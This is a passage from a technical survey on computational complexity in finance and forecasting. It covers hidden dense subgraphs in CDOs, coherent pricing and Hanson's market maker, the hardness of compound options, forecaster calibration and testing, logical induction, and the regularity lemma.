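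This conjecture is false. Buhai and colleagues disproved a version about slower algorithms and found a polynomial-time counterexample for two-sided graphs, the kind that represents a bank's portfolio. *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) disproves the standard version for ordinary graphs. Mao's graphs look perfectly random to anyone who examines only a small number of possible lines at a time, but a linear algebra test recognizes them even after noise has changed a small share of the lines. GPT 5.6 helped develop the construction, and GPT 6 helped make the test run in time proportional to the size of the graph.

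Neither counterexample provides a way to find booby traps. Both work because the planted graphs have a hidden algebraic structure, and nobody has found such a structure in a randomly planted dense subgraph. Buhai and colleagues still count the failure of low-degree tests as evidence of hardness, but it is weaker evidence than it seemed a few years ago.

*Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection* (Chen and Li, 2026) shows that part of the conjecture still holds for sparse random graphs. If low-degree tests cannot detect certain planted patterns, then no test can detect them after some noise is added, however much computing power it uses. This theorem cannot show that a booby trap is hard to find, because a buyer with unlimited computing power can find one.

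### Making the seller use a published graph

Zuckerman (2019), in *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives*, proposes that the seller build the portfolio from a published graph proven to have no dense subgraph, instead of designing its own. The seller still decides which asset goes where in the graph, but no choice can concentrate the lemons very much. Buyers only have to check that the portfolio matches the graph. A regulator could require this, or a seller could do it to attract buyers.

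For a small example, arrange nine CDOs in a three-by-three grid and create 12 assets, one for each row, column and diagonal. (A diagonal that leaves the grid on one side continues on the other, so there are six.) Each asset belongs to the three CDOs on its line, and each CDO contains four assets. A good asset pays each of its CDOs $1 with probability 1/2, and a lemon pays nothing. The senior tranche of each CDO receives the first dollar. If two of the assets are lemons, the nine senior tranches have the following total expected payoffs:

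| CDOs the two lemons share | CDOs with no lemons | CDOs with one | CDOs with two | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 6 | 0 | $8.06 |
| One | 4 | 4 | 1 | $8.00 |
| All three | 6 | 0 | 3 | $7.88 |

The last row is impossible in the grid because two lines never cross more than once. The seller can therefore take at most 6 cents from the buyers by choosing where to put the lemons, compared with 19 cents if she could design her own graph.

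Zuckerman's general argument uses expanders. The neighbours of a set of assets are the CDOs that contain at least one of them, and a unique neighbour contains exactly one. Let d now be the number of CDOs that each asset belongs to, so ℓ lemons have at most dℓ neighbours. In the expanders Zuckerman uses, every set of ℓ assets, up to some maximum size, has at least (d − Δ)ℓ neighbours, where Δ is small compared with d. In the grid, d = 3 and any two assets have at least five neighbours, so Δ = 1/2.

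The lemons occupy dℓ places in total, spread over at least (d − Δ)ℓ CDOs, so at most Δℓ of these places are in a CDO that already has a lemon. Each of these extra places can stop at most one CDO from having exactly one lemon, so at least (d − 2Δ)ℓ CDOs contain exactly one. This is true wherever the seller puts the lemons. Any two arrangements are therefore nearly the same, because at most 2Δℓ places in each can be in CDOs with more than one lemon.

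Replacing one good asset in a CDO with a lemon lowers a tranche's expected payoff by at most δ, the difference between the expected payoffs of a good asset and a lemon. Zuckerman proves that rearranging the lemons changes the total value of the senior tranches by at most 2Δℓδ. The same limit applies to any other tranche. For an arbitrary graph the limit is dℓδ, so the published graph's limit is 2Δ/d times that size. In the grid, the limit falls from $3 to $1.

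Zuckerman uses expanders constructed by Guruswami, Umans and Vadhan, sized so that 2Δ/d approaches zero as portfolios grow. Most random graphs are also excellent expanders, but nobody knows a fast way to certify that a particular graph is one. Detecting tampering in an arbitrary portfolio can therefore be infeasible, even though it is easy to construct a portfolio in which tampering achieves little.

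### Limits of the published graph

The method works only if the lemons are few enough to be spread out. In the earlier example, 200 lemon classes each appear in 25 pools, so they occupy 5,000 places in only 1,000 pools. No graph could put most of those places in separate pools. Zuckerman suggests that a related kind of graph, called a randomness extractor, might work when assets appear in many derivatives, but leaves this open.

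The explicit construction also needs much larger portfolios. For 4,000 classes and 1,000 pools, Zuckerman's formula gives a worse limit than the one for an arbitrary graph whenever it allows even one lemon. A bank of this size would need a different graph with its own proof.

In other respects the model is more realistic than that of Arora and colleagues. Assets can depend on one another through common factors such as the housing market, lemons can have some value, and the theorem covers every tranche. But there are only two kinds of asset, every asset belongs to the same number of CDOs, and the results do not extend to CDO-squareds. Publishing the graph also does not remove the ordinary lemon cost. If every asset is a lemon, rearranging them makes no difference, but the buyers still have a worthless portfolio.

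Zuckerman considers two simpler ways to keep the seller from choosing the arrangement. The first is to generate it from a cryptographic hash of the current time, a scrambled number that anyone can recompute. But the seller could try many different times and ways of naming the assets until she found a profitable arrangement. In the earlier example, she could name the assets so that any six pools she picked each contained 30 lemon classes. The second way is to use the digits of π, which would remove the choice of time, but nobody has proved that they would produce a fair arrangement.

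Arora and colleagues suggest using random numbers from a trusted public authority. If the authority drew them after the bank had published a numbered list of its assets, the bank could not label the assets to suit the result. Random numbers would still leave a tiny chance of an unfair arrangement, whereas Zuckerman's proof rules one out.

### Changing what the derivative pays for

Arora and colleagues also propose changing the payoff function. About √D lemons can make a large difference to an ordinary CDO's payoff, so they recommend functions that respond only when there are many more lemons. The bank would then need a denser booby trap, which known algorithms could find. Their 2012 paper leaves the construction for later work, but computer scientists know several functions with this property.

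One possibility is a contract that pays if an odd number of assets default. If even one asset in the pool has an independent 50% chance of defaulting, the contract pays with probability 1/2 however many of the others are lemons. The disadvantage is that one more default can turn a worthless contract into one that pays.

A tree of majorities avoids this problem. It puts the assets into groups of three, takes the majority result in each group, and repeats this with the results until one is left. In a pool of 6,561 assets that each default with probability 1/2, a contract that depends on a simple majority fails half the time. About 55 lemons raise this to 75%. With the tree, the bank needs at least 128 lemons to reach 75%, which makes the left side of the four-cycle condition nearly 30 times larger for the same number of tampered pools. But the tree-based contract still fails half the time without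 lemons, so it would not replace the safe senior tranches that investors wanted from CDOs.

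## Pricing every combination of events consistently

The buyer of a CDO has to judge one seller's products, but a market that is efficient on every question must also have prices that are consistent with one another.

Suppose three horses, A, B and C, run a race, and each winning bet pays $1. "A beats B" costs 70 cents, and so do "B beats C" and "C beats A". Each price looks reasonable alone, but at most two of the bets can win, because no order of finish makes all three true. Anyone who sells one of each collects $2.10, pays out at most $2 and keeps at least 10 cents. Traders on real platforms have profited from contradictions about as simple as this, and researchers use similar ones to test AI forecasters.

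Prices are coherent if they agree with a single probability distribution over the possible outcomes. Traders can always make a riskless profit when prices are incoherent, but never when they are coherent, because every trade at coherent prices has an expected profit of zero under that distribution. Coherent prices can still be inaccurate. For example, it is coherent to price every bet that one horse will beat another at 50 cents, but those prices are badly wrong if horse A is much faster than the others.

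Racetracks handle each type of bet separately, so their odds are likely to contradict each other in simple ways. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008) point out in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* that a bet on a horse to win has no direct effect on its odds of finishing in the top two. A trader can catch this kind of contradiction by comparing the two odds, but can find others only by considering many bets together.

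### Finding a contradiction

A dot can represent each horse, and an arrow can represent each bet, pointing from the horse it backs to the horse it needs to lose. If k arrows form a loop, at most k − 1 of the bets can win, so selling them all is riskless if their prices add up to more than k − 1. A computer can check for such a loop in polynomial time, even if there are a huge number of loops, by treating 1 minus the price as the length of each arrow and searching for a loop shorter than 1.

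Prices can pass this test and still be incoherent. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2007), in *Betting on Permutations*, give an example with nine bets on six candidates. With suitable labels, the bets are:

- at 50 cents each: A beats B, C beats D, E beats F
- at 99 cents each: B beats C, B beats E, D beats A, D beats E, F beats A, F beats C

The loop from A to B to C to D and back to A contains four bets that cost $2.98 together. Three of them can win, so someone who sold this loop could lose 2 cents. Selling any other loop is no better. But selling all nine bets guarantees a profit of at least 44 cents, because they bring in $7.44 and at most seven can win. Any two of the 50-cent bets belong to a loop of four, which makes three such loops. Each loop has at least one losing bet, and no bet is in all three loops, so at least two of the nine bets must lose.

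A pair bet, which pays if one competitor finishes ahead of another, can be drawn as an arrow between the two. To find out how much a set of these bets could cost her, a seller needs to know how many can win together. This means finding the smallest number of arrows whose removal would break every loop, an NP-hard problem called minimum feedback arc set. Chen and colleagues used it to prove that finding the most profitable set of pair bets is NP-hard, whether or not traders can take part of a bet. If they can, detecting a contradiction among prices is hard too. By a standard theorem in optimization, a fast test for contradictions would give a fast way to solve minimum feedback arc set.

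Bets on logical combinations of events lead to a similar problem, called probabilistic satisfiability, which is the problem of deciding whether any probability distribution agrees with a given list of prices for logical formulas. It is NP-hard because a test for coherent prices would also solve 3-SAT. If a bet on each condition of a 3-SAT puzzle is priced at $1, the prices are coherent exactly when all the conditions can hold together. The problem is also in NP, and therefore NP-complete, because coherent prices for k bets always agree with some distribution over at most k + 1 outcomes, which is short enough to check in polynomial time.

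In general, there is no known short proof that prices are incoherent. Suppose a puzzle has 1,000 conditions, and a bet that pays $1 if a given condition holds costs 99.95 cents, so the full set costs $999.50. If the puzzle has no solution, at least one condition must fail, and selling the set earns at least 50 cents. If it has a solution, the seller could lose 50 cents. A trader may therefore know exactly which bets to sell but be unable to tell whether the trade is riskless. *Betting on Permutations* cites an earlier result that matching bets of this general kind is co-NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose "no" answers are easy to check.

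Contradictions between prices are easy to find if the bets are simple enough. If every bet has the form "horse A finishes third", the prices fit in a table with a row for each horse and a column for each position. The prices are coherent exactly when none is negative and every row and column adds up to 1, so checking a race with 20 horses takes 40 sums. Chen and colleagues also give a polynomial-time method for bets on several positions at once, such as "A finishes second or fourth", if traders will accept part of an order.

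### Hanson's market maker

Instead of leaving traders to find the contradictions, the operator of a market can compute every price from a single formula. The economist Robin Hanson designed the most widely used formula of this kind, the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR). A program that follows it will buy or sell any bet at any time. Let q(ω) be the number of shares it has sold that pay $1 if outcome ω happens. The price of a share in that outcome is

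p(ω) = e^(q(ω)/b) / Σ e^(q(τ)/b)

where the sum is over every possible outcome τ, and b is a constant that the operator chooses. A bet that pays in several outcomes costs the sum of their prices. The prices of the outcomes are positive and add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution, and the prices of all the bets are automatically coherent.

Suppose b is 100, and traders buy 100 shares of "A beats B" and 100 shares of "B beats C". Each bet increases the weight of every order of finish that would make it true by a factor of e, or about 2.72.

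| Order of finish | True bets | Weight of each | Price of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | Both | 7.39 | 0.38 |
| ACB, CAB | A beats B | 2.72 | 0.14 |
| BAC, BCA | B beats C | 2.72 | 0.14 |
| CBA | Neither | 1 | 0.05 |

"A beats C" pays in the orders ABC, ACB and BAC, so it now costs 67 cents, up from 50 cents at the start. Nobody has bet on it, but the formula raised its price to reflect what the two purchases imply about it.

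If the market starts with no shares sold, the operator can lose at most b times the natural logarithm of the number of outcomes. When the outcomes are the possible orders of finish in a 20-horse race and b = 100, the limit is about $4,200. But the formula requires a huge amount of computation, since it adds up a weight for each of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders.

### Why exact prices are #P-hard

In some cases, a shortcut avoids adding up the weights one by one. In a 2008 paper, Chen and colleagues mention a polynomial-time method for bets on how far a team will advance in a knockout tournament, but they prove that computing exact LMSR prices is #P-hard for three other simple types of bet.

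The proof for pair bets uses the market maker to count the orders that satisfy a set of bets. For example, to count the orders of three horses that satisfy both "A beats B" and "A beats C", we buy enough shares of each bet to multiply the weight of every order that satisfies it by 3! = 6. The two orders in which A finishes first then have weight 36 each, two others have weight 6 each, and the remaining two have weight 1 each. Dividing the total weight of 86 by 36 gives about 2.4, which rounds down to the correct answer of 2.

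The same method works for n horses and k conditions, with n! in place of 6. Each order that satisfies all the conditions has weight (n!)^k, and the other orders together weigh too little to affect the rounded answer. A trader can calculate the total weight from the prices or from the amount the market maker charges. Counting the orders that satisfy a list of such conditions is #P-hard, so computing the prices is also #P-hard.

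For bets on two events, such as "the Democrat wins Ohio or Florida", the proof relies on counting the solutions of puzzles with two terms in each condition. Finding one solution is easy, but counting them all is #P-hard. The algorithm in OpenAI's October 2026 result also counts solutions, according to Computational Complexity, so counting no longer appears to need fully exponential time.

*Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (2025) proves that prices for two-event bets are also #P-hard to compute for another type of market maker, which keeps its expected logarithmic utility constant.

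These proofs require precise prices. With n horses, as many as n! finishing orders may satisfy the conditions, so an exact count for 20 horses can require prices accurate to about 18 digits. Prices rounded to the nearest cent give far less information about the count. The proofs therefore don't show whether prices accurate enough for trading are hard to compute.

### What VP ≠ VNP adds

For bets on positions, the price is a ratio of two permanents. The permanent of a square table of numbers is a sum of products, one for each way of choosing exactly one entry from every row and column. The determinant uses the same products but gives half of them a minus sign, which makes it much easier to compute.

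Let B be the table with entries B(i, j) = e^(q(i, j)/b), where q(i, j) is the number of shares sold of "horse i finishes in position j". Choosing one entry from each row and column amounts to choosing an order of finish, and the product is that order's weight. The permanent of B is therefore the total weight, and the price of the bet is

p(i, j) = B(i, j) × perm(B without row i and column j) / perm(B)

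The prices of pair bets and two-event bets do not take this form in the 2008 paper, so the November 2026 proof that VP ≠ VNP applies directly only to position bets.

Without the proof that VP ≠ VNP, we could say only that exact prices are infeasible if #P-hard problems are, and nobody has proved that #P-hard problems are infeasible. The proof needs no such assumption, but it covers only computations made up of additions and multiplications. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that in Anthropic's proof, computing the permanent of an n-by-n table takes at least exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) operations, where Ω hides a constant factor. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds grow faster than any polynomial in n.

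Computing exact LMSR prices for position bets therefore takes more than a polynomial number of arithmetic operations. Chen and colleagues show how to recover the permanent from n − 1 prices, so a short calculation of the prices would also yield a short one for the permanent. Allowing division does not change this, because a classic result shows how to remove divisions from such a calculation with a modest increase in the number of operations.

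The bound does not apply to ordinary programs. Computational Complexity explains that VP ≠ VNP does not imply even its closest equivalent for circuits that work on bits. After the proofs, Aaronson raised his confidence that P ≠ NP only from 95% to 96%.

The bound is also weak at realistic sizes. If the hidden constant is one and the logarithms are base two, the bound for 1,000 horses is about three million operations, which a laptop could do in less than a second. The best known exact method takes about 2ⁿ steps for n horses. That is far too many for 1,000 horses but only about a million for 20, so an actual horse race is small enough to price exactly.

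For larger markets, an approximation is enough. In 2001 Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda found a randomized polynomial-time algorithm that approximates the permanent of any table of non-negative numbers to within any chosen percentage. The weights in B are always positive, so the algorithm can price position bets to within, say, 1%. This is consistent with VP ≠ VNP, which concerns only the exact value.

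An operator can also keep the prices coherent without computing a permanent. Chen and colleagues propose storing only the table of position prices. When someone buys a bet, the program increases the entry for that bet, then alternately rescales the rows and columns until each adds up to 1 again. This takes polynomial time for any chosen accuracy and limits how much the operator can lose.

They describe this as an approximation to the LMSR, but the prices can differ noticeably. Suppose horses A, B and C start out equal, and a trader buys enough shares to double the weight of the orders in which A finishes first. The LMSR then gives A, B and C prices of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 to win, while rescaling gives 0.44, 0.28 and 0.28. Both sets of prices are coherent. So for position bets, a bounded market maker can avoid contradictions, and the difficulty of computing the permanent comes from trying to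 match the LMSR's prices.

### Options on options

Consistent pricing can also be hard when all the contracts depend on one share. A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price on a fixed date. A compound option is an option to buy another option. To price an ordinary option, a bank can simulate 1,000 possible share prices on that date and average the payoffs. To price a compound option, it also needs the value of the underlying option in each simulated future, which may take another 1,000 simulations each time. At that rate, two layers take a million simulations and three take a billion.

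Braverman and Pasricha (2014) prove in *The computational hardness of pricing compound options* that the general pricing problem is PSPACE-hard if the number of layers is unlimited. Each layer adds a decision by the holder followed by a random change in the share price. This resembles the two-player game used as the standard PSPACE-hard problem, except that chance takes the place of one player.

Pricing such an option is hard for a different reason than pricing a booby-trapped CDO. It is not a trapdoor question, because nobody in the model has private information or tries to cheat. The seller may therefore be no better able than the buyer to find the right price.

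The result matters less for the compound options that banks sell, which usually have only two layers. Squaring the number of simulations takes much more computation but is often feasible. Simulation may not be necessary, because Robert Geske published a formula in 1979 for an option on an option when the share price follows the standard random-walk model.

### Removing contradictions in practice

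In *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming*, Kroer, Dudík and colleagues (2016) tested whether software could keep prices consistent in a large market despite the worst-case results. They used about 88,000 trades from a play-money market that Yahoo ran on the 2010 US college basketball tournament. The tournament's 63 games had 2⁶³ possible outcomes, and the trades covered about 5,000 securities, including "Duke wins more games than Cornell".

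Their program runs a separate LMSR for each question, such as how many games Duke will win. This is fast, but the prices can become inconsistent with one another. If Duke and Cornell both won their first four games, they would meet in the fifth round, so only one of them could win five or more. The price of Duke winning five or more and the price of Cornell doing so must therefore add up to at most $1, but the separate markets don't enforce this.

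After each trade, the program looks for the nearest coherent prices:

1. It keeps a short list of possible tournament results and finds the mixture of them that comes closest to the current prices.
2. It uses an integer-programming solver to find another result that would bring the mixture closer. (Integer programming means finding the best whole-number solution to a set of linear constraints.)
3. It adds this result to the list and repeats the process until the remaining improvement is small.

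The distance between the old prices and the nearest coherent ones equals the largest risk-free profit a trader could make. The program makes the trade itself, so the market maker keeps the profit. Kroer and colleagues want to attract "traders that provide information rather than computation".

Integer programming is NP-hard, so the solver can take too long. If a new trade arrives before it finishes, the program stops and either leaves the prices unchanged or uses a coherent set it has already found. When the solver finished in time, the prices were more accurate than those from an earlier method that enforced only a list of simple rules. When it was too slow, the program could still work out which bets the completed games had already decided, which also improved accuracy. The experiment is good evidence that a real market can be much easier to price than the worst case, though a basketball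 tournament has an unusually simple structure.

### Where approximation also fails

How well a trader can approximate the best set of pair bets depends on which pairs have bets. If there is one bet on every pair, *How to rank with few errors* (Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy, 2006) gives a polynomial-time algorithm she can use to find an order in which the number of losing bets is within any chosen percentage of the minimum.

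If only some pairs have bets, even a rough answer can be hard to find. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the unique games conjecture, which Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) lists among that month's results. Earlier work had shown that the conjecture implies it is NP-hard to distinguish sets of pair bets where some order makes 99% of them win from sets where no order makes more than 51% win. Some order always makes at least half the bets win, because each bet wins under either a given order or its reverse. Suppose every bet costs 90 cents and pays $1 if it wins, and a trader sells them all. She could lose 9 cents per bet in the first case, but is sure to gain at least 39 cents per bet in the second.

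Bets on logical conditions have the same problem. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that it is NP-hard to distinguish 3-SAT puzzles that have a solution from those in which only slightly more than seven-eighths of the conditions can be true at once. In the example with 1,000 bets at 99.95 cents each, a puzzle without a solution of this kind offers a riskless profit of more than $120, or over 12% of the total price. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time trader can always recognize such an opportunity.

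LMSR prices for pair bets can be equally hard to approximate. If traders have bought very large numbers of shares in bets that form many loops, nearly all the weight falls on the finishing orders that make the most bets true. Anyone who could compute each price to within 25 cents could find one of these orders by taking one pair of horses at a time, checking which was likelier to finish ahead, and buying enough shares to make that result almost certain before moving to the next pair. Finding such an order is NP-hard, so quoting prices even this roughly is NP-hard too.

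These are all worst-case results, and they do not mean that a bounded agent must contradict itself. An agent could draw 1,000 orders of finish at random and price every bet at the share of those orders in which it wins. Its prices would be coherent on every question about the race, because they would all come from the same distribution. (It would give away for nothing any bet that won in none of the 1,000 orders, so a real market maker would need to add a small amount to such prices.)

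Pricing every combination of events consistently becomes hard when the prices must also reflect what the agent knows. If the agent learns that a 3-SAT formula with 10,000 variables is true, it should draw only from outcomes that satisfy the formula, and it may be unable to find even one. A more realistic aim for an agent with limited computing power is to avoid contradictions that other such agents could exploit, which is the standard used in logical induction.

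## What a bounded forecaster can guarantee

Every forecasting program does badly on some sequence of events, so theorems can only guarantee something weaker than success on every question. For example, a theorem might guarantee that no polynomial-time trader can profit without limit, or that the forecasts are right on average over a large set of questions.

### A sequence that does the opposite of each forecast

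Suppose a program forecasts the probability of snow each day from the weather so far. Anyone with a copy of the program can construct a sequence of weather that defeats it by running it for each day and choosing snow if the forecast is below 50% and no snow otherwise. One such program uses Laplace's rule, which forecasts the number of snowy days so far plus one, divided by the number of days so far plus two.

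| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 50% | 33% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 43% |
| Snow | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

It snows every second day, never when the forecast is 50% and always when it is lower. A better program would detect this simple pattern, but the same method would produce a different sequence that the better program forecasts badly.

Generating the sequence takes little more time than forecasting, because each day requires one run of the forecasting program and one comparison. If the forecasting program takes n² steps on day n, the first 1,000 days take about 330 million steps. So for every polynomial-time forecaster, some polynomial-time program produces events that the forecaster gets wrong, and the proof does not need P ≠ NP or any other unproved assumption. The forecaster is not efficient relative to an observer who knows how the sequence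 is generated and has a copy of the forecaster and slightly more time.

This is called a diagonal argument, and Hilary Putnam used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to reduce scientific inference to a formula. According to Sterkenburg's *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Putnam showed that no method based on a formula of Carnap's kind can both be carried out by a computer and eventually learn any computable pattern. Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin later defined a predictor that learns every computable pattern, but no program can compute its probabilities to a chosen accuracy. Sterkenburg argues that the diagonal argument ultimately rules out even this weaker kind of universal learner.

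*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) applied the idea to calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecast 30%, and likewise for every other forecast. Oakes lets the chance of rain depend on the forecast x. If x is at most 50%, it rains with probability x + 50%, and otherwise with probability 1 − x. No forecast matches the frequency of rain it produces. For example, a forecast of 30% leads to rain 80% of the time, and a forecast of 70% leads to rain 30% of the time.

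Such failures are common in one mathematical sense. Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* proves that the sequences on which a given forecaster is calibrated form a "meagre" set, which topologists regard as negligible. On a typical sequence, no computable forecaster is calibrated. Such a sequence cannot be computable, because a program that computed it could predict it perfectly. Yet any forecaster who starts with a probability distribution over sequences and updates it by Bayes' rule assigns probability 1 to being calibrated.

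### Forecasting with coin tosses

The result about calibration does not apply to a forecaster who randomises. In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) review their 1998 theorem, which gives a randomised method that almost surely becomes calibrated on any sequence, even if an opponent chooses the weather and knows the method and all past forecasts. But the opponent must choose each day's weather before seeing that day's forecast.

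If the forecaster tosses a coin each day to choose between 49% and 51%, the opponent can no longer make it snow on exactly the days with the lower forecast, because he does not know which days those will be. In the long run, it snows equally often after both forecasts. If it snows about half the time, she is calibrated to within about one percentage point. If it snows 80% of the time, she will notice and raise both forecasts.

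The proof treats forecasting as a game that lasts t days. The forecaster may announce only multiples of 1/k, and she tries to minimize her calibration score,

C = Σ (ρ(p) − p)² · n(p)/t

where n(p) is the number of days on which she forecast p, ρ(p) is the share of those days on which it snowed, and the sum is over all the permitted forecasts. If the opponent had to reveal his strategy first, she could calculate the probability of snow each day and round it to the nearest multiple of 1/k. In a long enough game, this would keep her expected score below 1/k. The minimax theorem for two-player games then implies that, by randomising, she can do equally well without knowing his strategy.

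This version of the proof shows only that a suitable strategy exists. With k = 10 and ten days, the forecaster would have to choose among mixtures of 11¹⁰²³ possible strategies. Later proofs give practical methods.

Calibration is also a weak standard. If it snows every second day, a constant forecast of 50% is perfectly calibrated, but a trader who could buy at that price would gain 50 cents a share by buying before each snowy day. One remedy is to require calibration on many subsequences, such as even-numbered days or days that follow snow. Foster and Vohra report that a randomised forecaster can satisfy any countable list of such rules, including every rule that a computer could apply. Even then, the forecasts are only guaranteed to look right eventually, in hindsight.

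### Testing a forecaster with limited computing power

In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni proved that other tests have the same weakness as calibration. If a test gives a verdict after a fixed number of days, and a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will almost certainly pass it, then a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can almost certainly pass it too by randomising her forecasts in a suitable way. The proof does not limit how much computing power she can use.

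A forecaster with limited computing power may fail. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) describes a fast test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by solving a hard computational problem. One version, from a 2006 draft, treats the outcomes as a number followed by a list of its possible factors. For example, the outcomes might spell out 39,888,977 in binary, followed by 7,019 and 5,683. The forecaster fails only if the factors are correct and she gave them a probability of less than, say, 1%.

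A forecaster who knows the true probabilities will pass at least 99% of the time, because correct factors that had less than a 1% chance of appearing seldom appear. An ignorant forecaster must be able to pass whatever number appears, so once she has seen it, her forecasts for the remaining outcomes must give the correct factors a probability of at least 1%. We could then factor the number by sampling several hundred sequences of remaining outcomes from her forecasts and checking each one.

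Fortnow and Vohra also give a fast test that a forecaster can pass only if she can solve PSPACE-hard problems. They then use a diagonal argument to show that, for any limit on forecasting time, there is a somewhat slower test and a single sequence on which every forecaster working within the limit eventually fails. A test can therefore catch a bounded forecaster who is bluffing, although by Sandroni's theorem an unbounded one could always escape detection.

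### Prices for mathematical statements

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) studies forecasts about mathematics. A share in a statement, such as Goldbach's conjecture, pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Its price is the forecaster's probability for the statement. Each day, a slow process such as a computer search for proofs outputs more theorems, and the forecaster publishes new prices. She aims to price statements accurately long before their proofs appear.

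The forecaster's opponents are programs that trade at her prices. On day n, a trader must produce its orders in time polynomial in n, so its time limit grows each day. Garrabrant and colleagues value its holdings in every way that is logically consistent with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if these possible values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion requires that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market, and a market that meets it is a logical inductor. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account, calls this a partial solution to the problem of reasoning without knowing everything that one's beliefs imply.

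Suppose the forecaster prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and the proof appears on day 100. A trader who buys one share a day has spent $49.50 by the end of day 99 and could lose all of it. From day 100, every share is certain to be worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day without limit. The forecaster can prevent this exploitation by raising the price to $1 at any later date, because the trader's total gain is then finite. Preventing such exploitation is a form of efficiency with respect to limited resources, but it allows mistakes as long as no trader can profit from them without limit.

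### How the algorithm sets prices

The diagonal argument poses an apparent problem for logical inductors. Consider the statement "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and traders should buy. If the price is 50 cents or more, it is false and they should sell. A trader that always buys 10 shares below 50 cents and sells 10 shares otherwise would want to trade at every price.

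Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by requiring each trader's orders to vary continuously with the price. A trader may buy 10 shares at 49 cents and sell 10 at 51 cents, but at some price in between its order must be zero. This has much the same effect as the coin tosses in the calibration theorem, because the opponent can no longer respond to the exact forecast.

When there are several traders, the algorithm looks for a price at which their orders cancel. Let p be the price in dollars, and suppose one trader orders 10 × (0.60 − p) shares and another orders 5 × (0.30 − p), where a negative order is a sale. At 50 cents, the first buys one share and the second sells one share, so this is the price. To cover every polynomial-time trader, the algorithm works as follows:

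1. It lists the possible trading programs and takes more of them into account each day.
2. It gives each trader a limited budget and shrinks any order that could lose more than the budget allows. The budgets are small enough that all the traders together can lose only a finite amount.
3. It combines their orders and finds prices for all the statements at which the combined trader has essentially no way to gain.

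A fixed-point theorem guarantees that there are prices at which the combined trader cannot exploit the market, and the algorithm chooses those prices. If any single trader could make unlimited profits from a limited stake, the combined trader would too, because the other traders can lose only a finite amount. So no single trader can exploit the market either.

### A distant digit of π

Suppose that a new statement of the form "digit number N of π is a 7" is added each day, and that N grows so fast that the algorithm cannot compute the digit on the day it must first price the statement. Suppose also that a tenth of these digits are 7s, with no pattern that a program as fast as the algorithm could find.

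If the algorithm kept pricing these statements at 15 cents, a trader could sell one share, wait for the process to publish the digit, and then sell another. The trader would gain 5 cents a share on average, or about $500 after 10,000 shares, give or take $30. By keeping its bets small compared to its funds, it could continue forever without risking more than a fixed amount. A buyer could profit in the same way if the price stayed at 5 cents, so the price must approach 10 cents.

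Each share is worth either $1 or nothing, so all of these prices are wrong, but they are efficient on the feasible reading. If the statement on day n is instead about the nth digit, a trader has time to compute that digit, so the algorithm must learn to price the statement close to its true value.

A logical inductor can also assign high prices to theorems before their proofs are published. If a polynomial-time program lists one theorem for each day, a trader could buy a share in each theorem on its day. The prices on those days must therefore approach $1, even if the proofs are so long that they appear much later.

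### What logical induction costs

The algorithm takes far more time than the traders do, since it simulates a growing number of them and finds prices by brute-force search. Some of this gap is unavoidable for any logical inductor. If the prices could be computed in polynomial time, a trader could compute them before choosing its orders. It could then determine whether "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents" was true, and repeatedly gain at least 50 cents a share by trading on new statements of this kind.

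The guarantees also hold only in the limit. The prices could be nonsense for the first million days without violating the criterion, since no trader can make an unlimited profit in a million days. The criterion also allows losses on a single trapdoor question. A trader whose program contains the factors of one huge number can profit from bets about that number only until the factors become public, so its total gain is finite.

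Logical inductors' prices become fully coherent only in the limit, so the inductors do not have to solve the hard problem of keeping them all exactly coherent. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

### Guarantees for forecasters of a definite size

Some theorems apply to forecasters of a fixed size, measured by the number of logic gates in a circuit. In these theorems, a large set of questions replaces the sequence of days. Each question has an n-bit description x, and its answer is yes with probability g(x), where g can be arbitrarily hard to compute. *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* (Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, 2009) proves that every such g has an efficient "simulator" h. No circuit below a chosen size can do much better than chance at distinguishing answers drawn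 using h's forecasts from the real answers.

We can think of h(x) as the price of a share that pays $1 if the answer is yes. A trader sees the question and buys f(x) shares, where f(x) is between −1 and 1. Its average profit on a randomly drawn question is

E[f(x) · (g(x) − h(x))]

The theorem, known as the complexity-theoretic regularity lemma, guarantees that this profit is at most ε for every trader with at most s gates. The simulator needs about s/ε² gates, up to a constant factor. It needs around ten billion gates to limit million-gate traders to an average profit of one cent.

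The proof starts by pricing every share at 50 cents. If a trader can still make more than ε on average, we move each price by ε · f(x), in the direction of the trader's order. The average squared error, E[(g(x) − h(x))²], then changes by

−2ε · E[f(x) · (g(x) − h(x))] + ε²

which is a fall of more than ε². The error starts at no more than 1/4 and cannot go below zero, so the process must end. For ε = 0.1, it takes at most 33 corrections, even after allowing for rounding.

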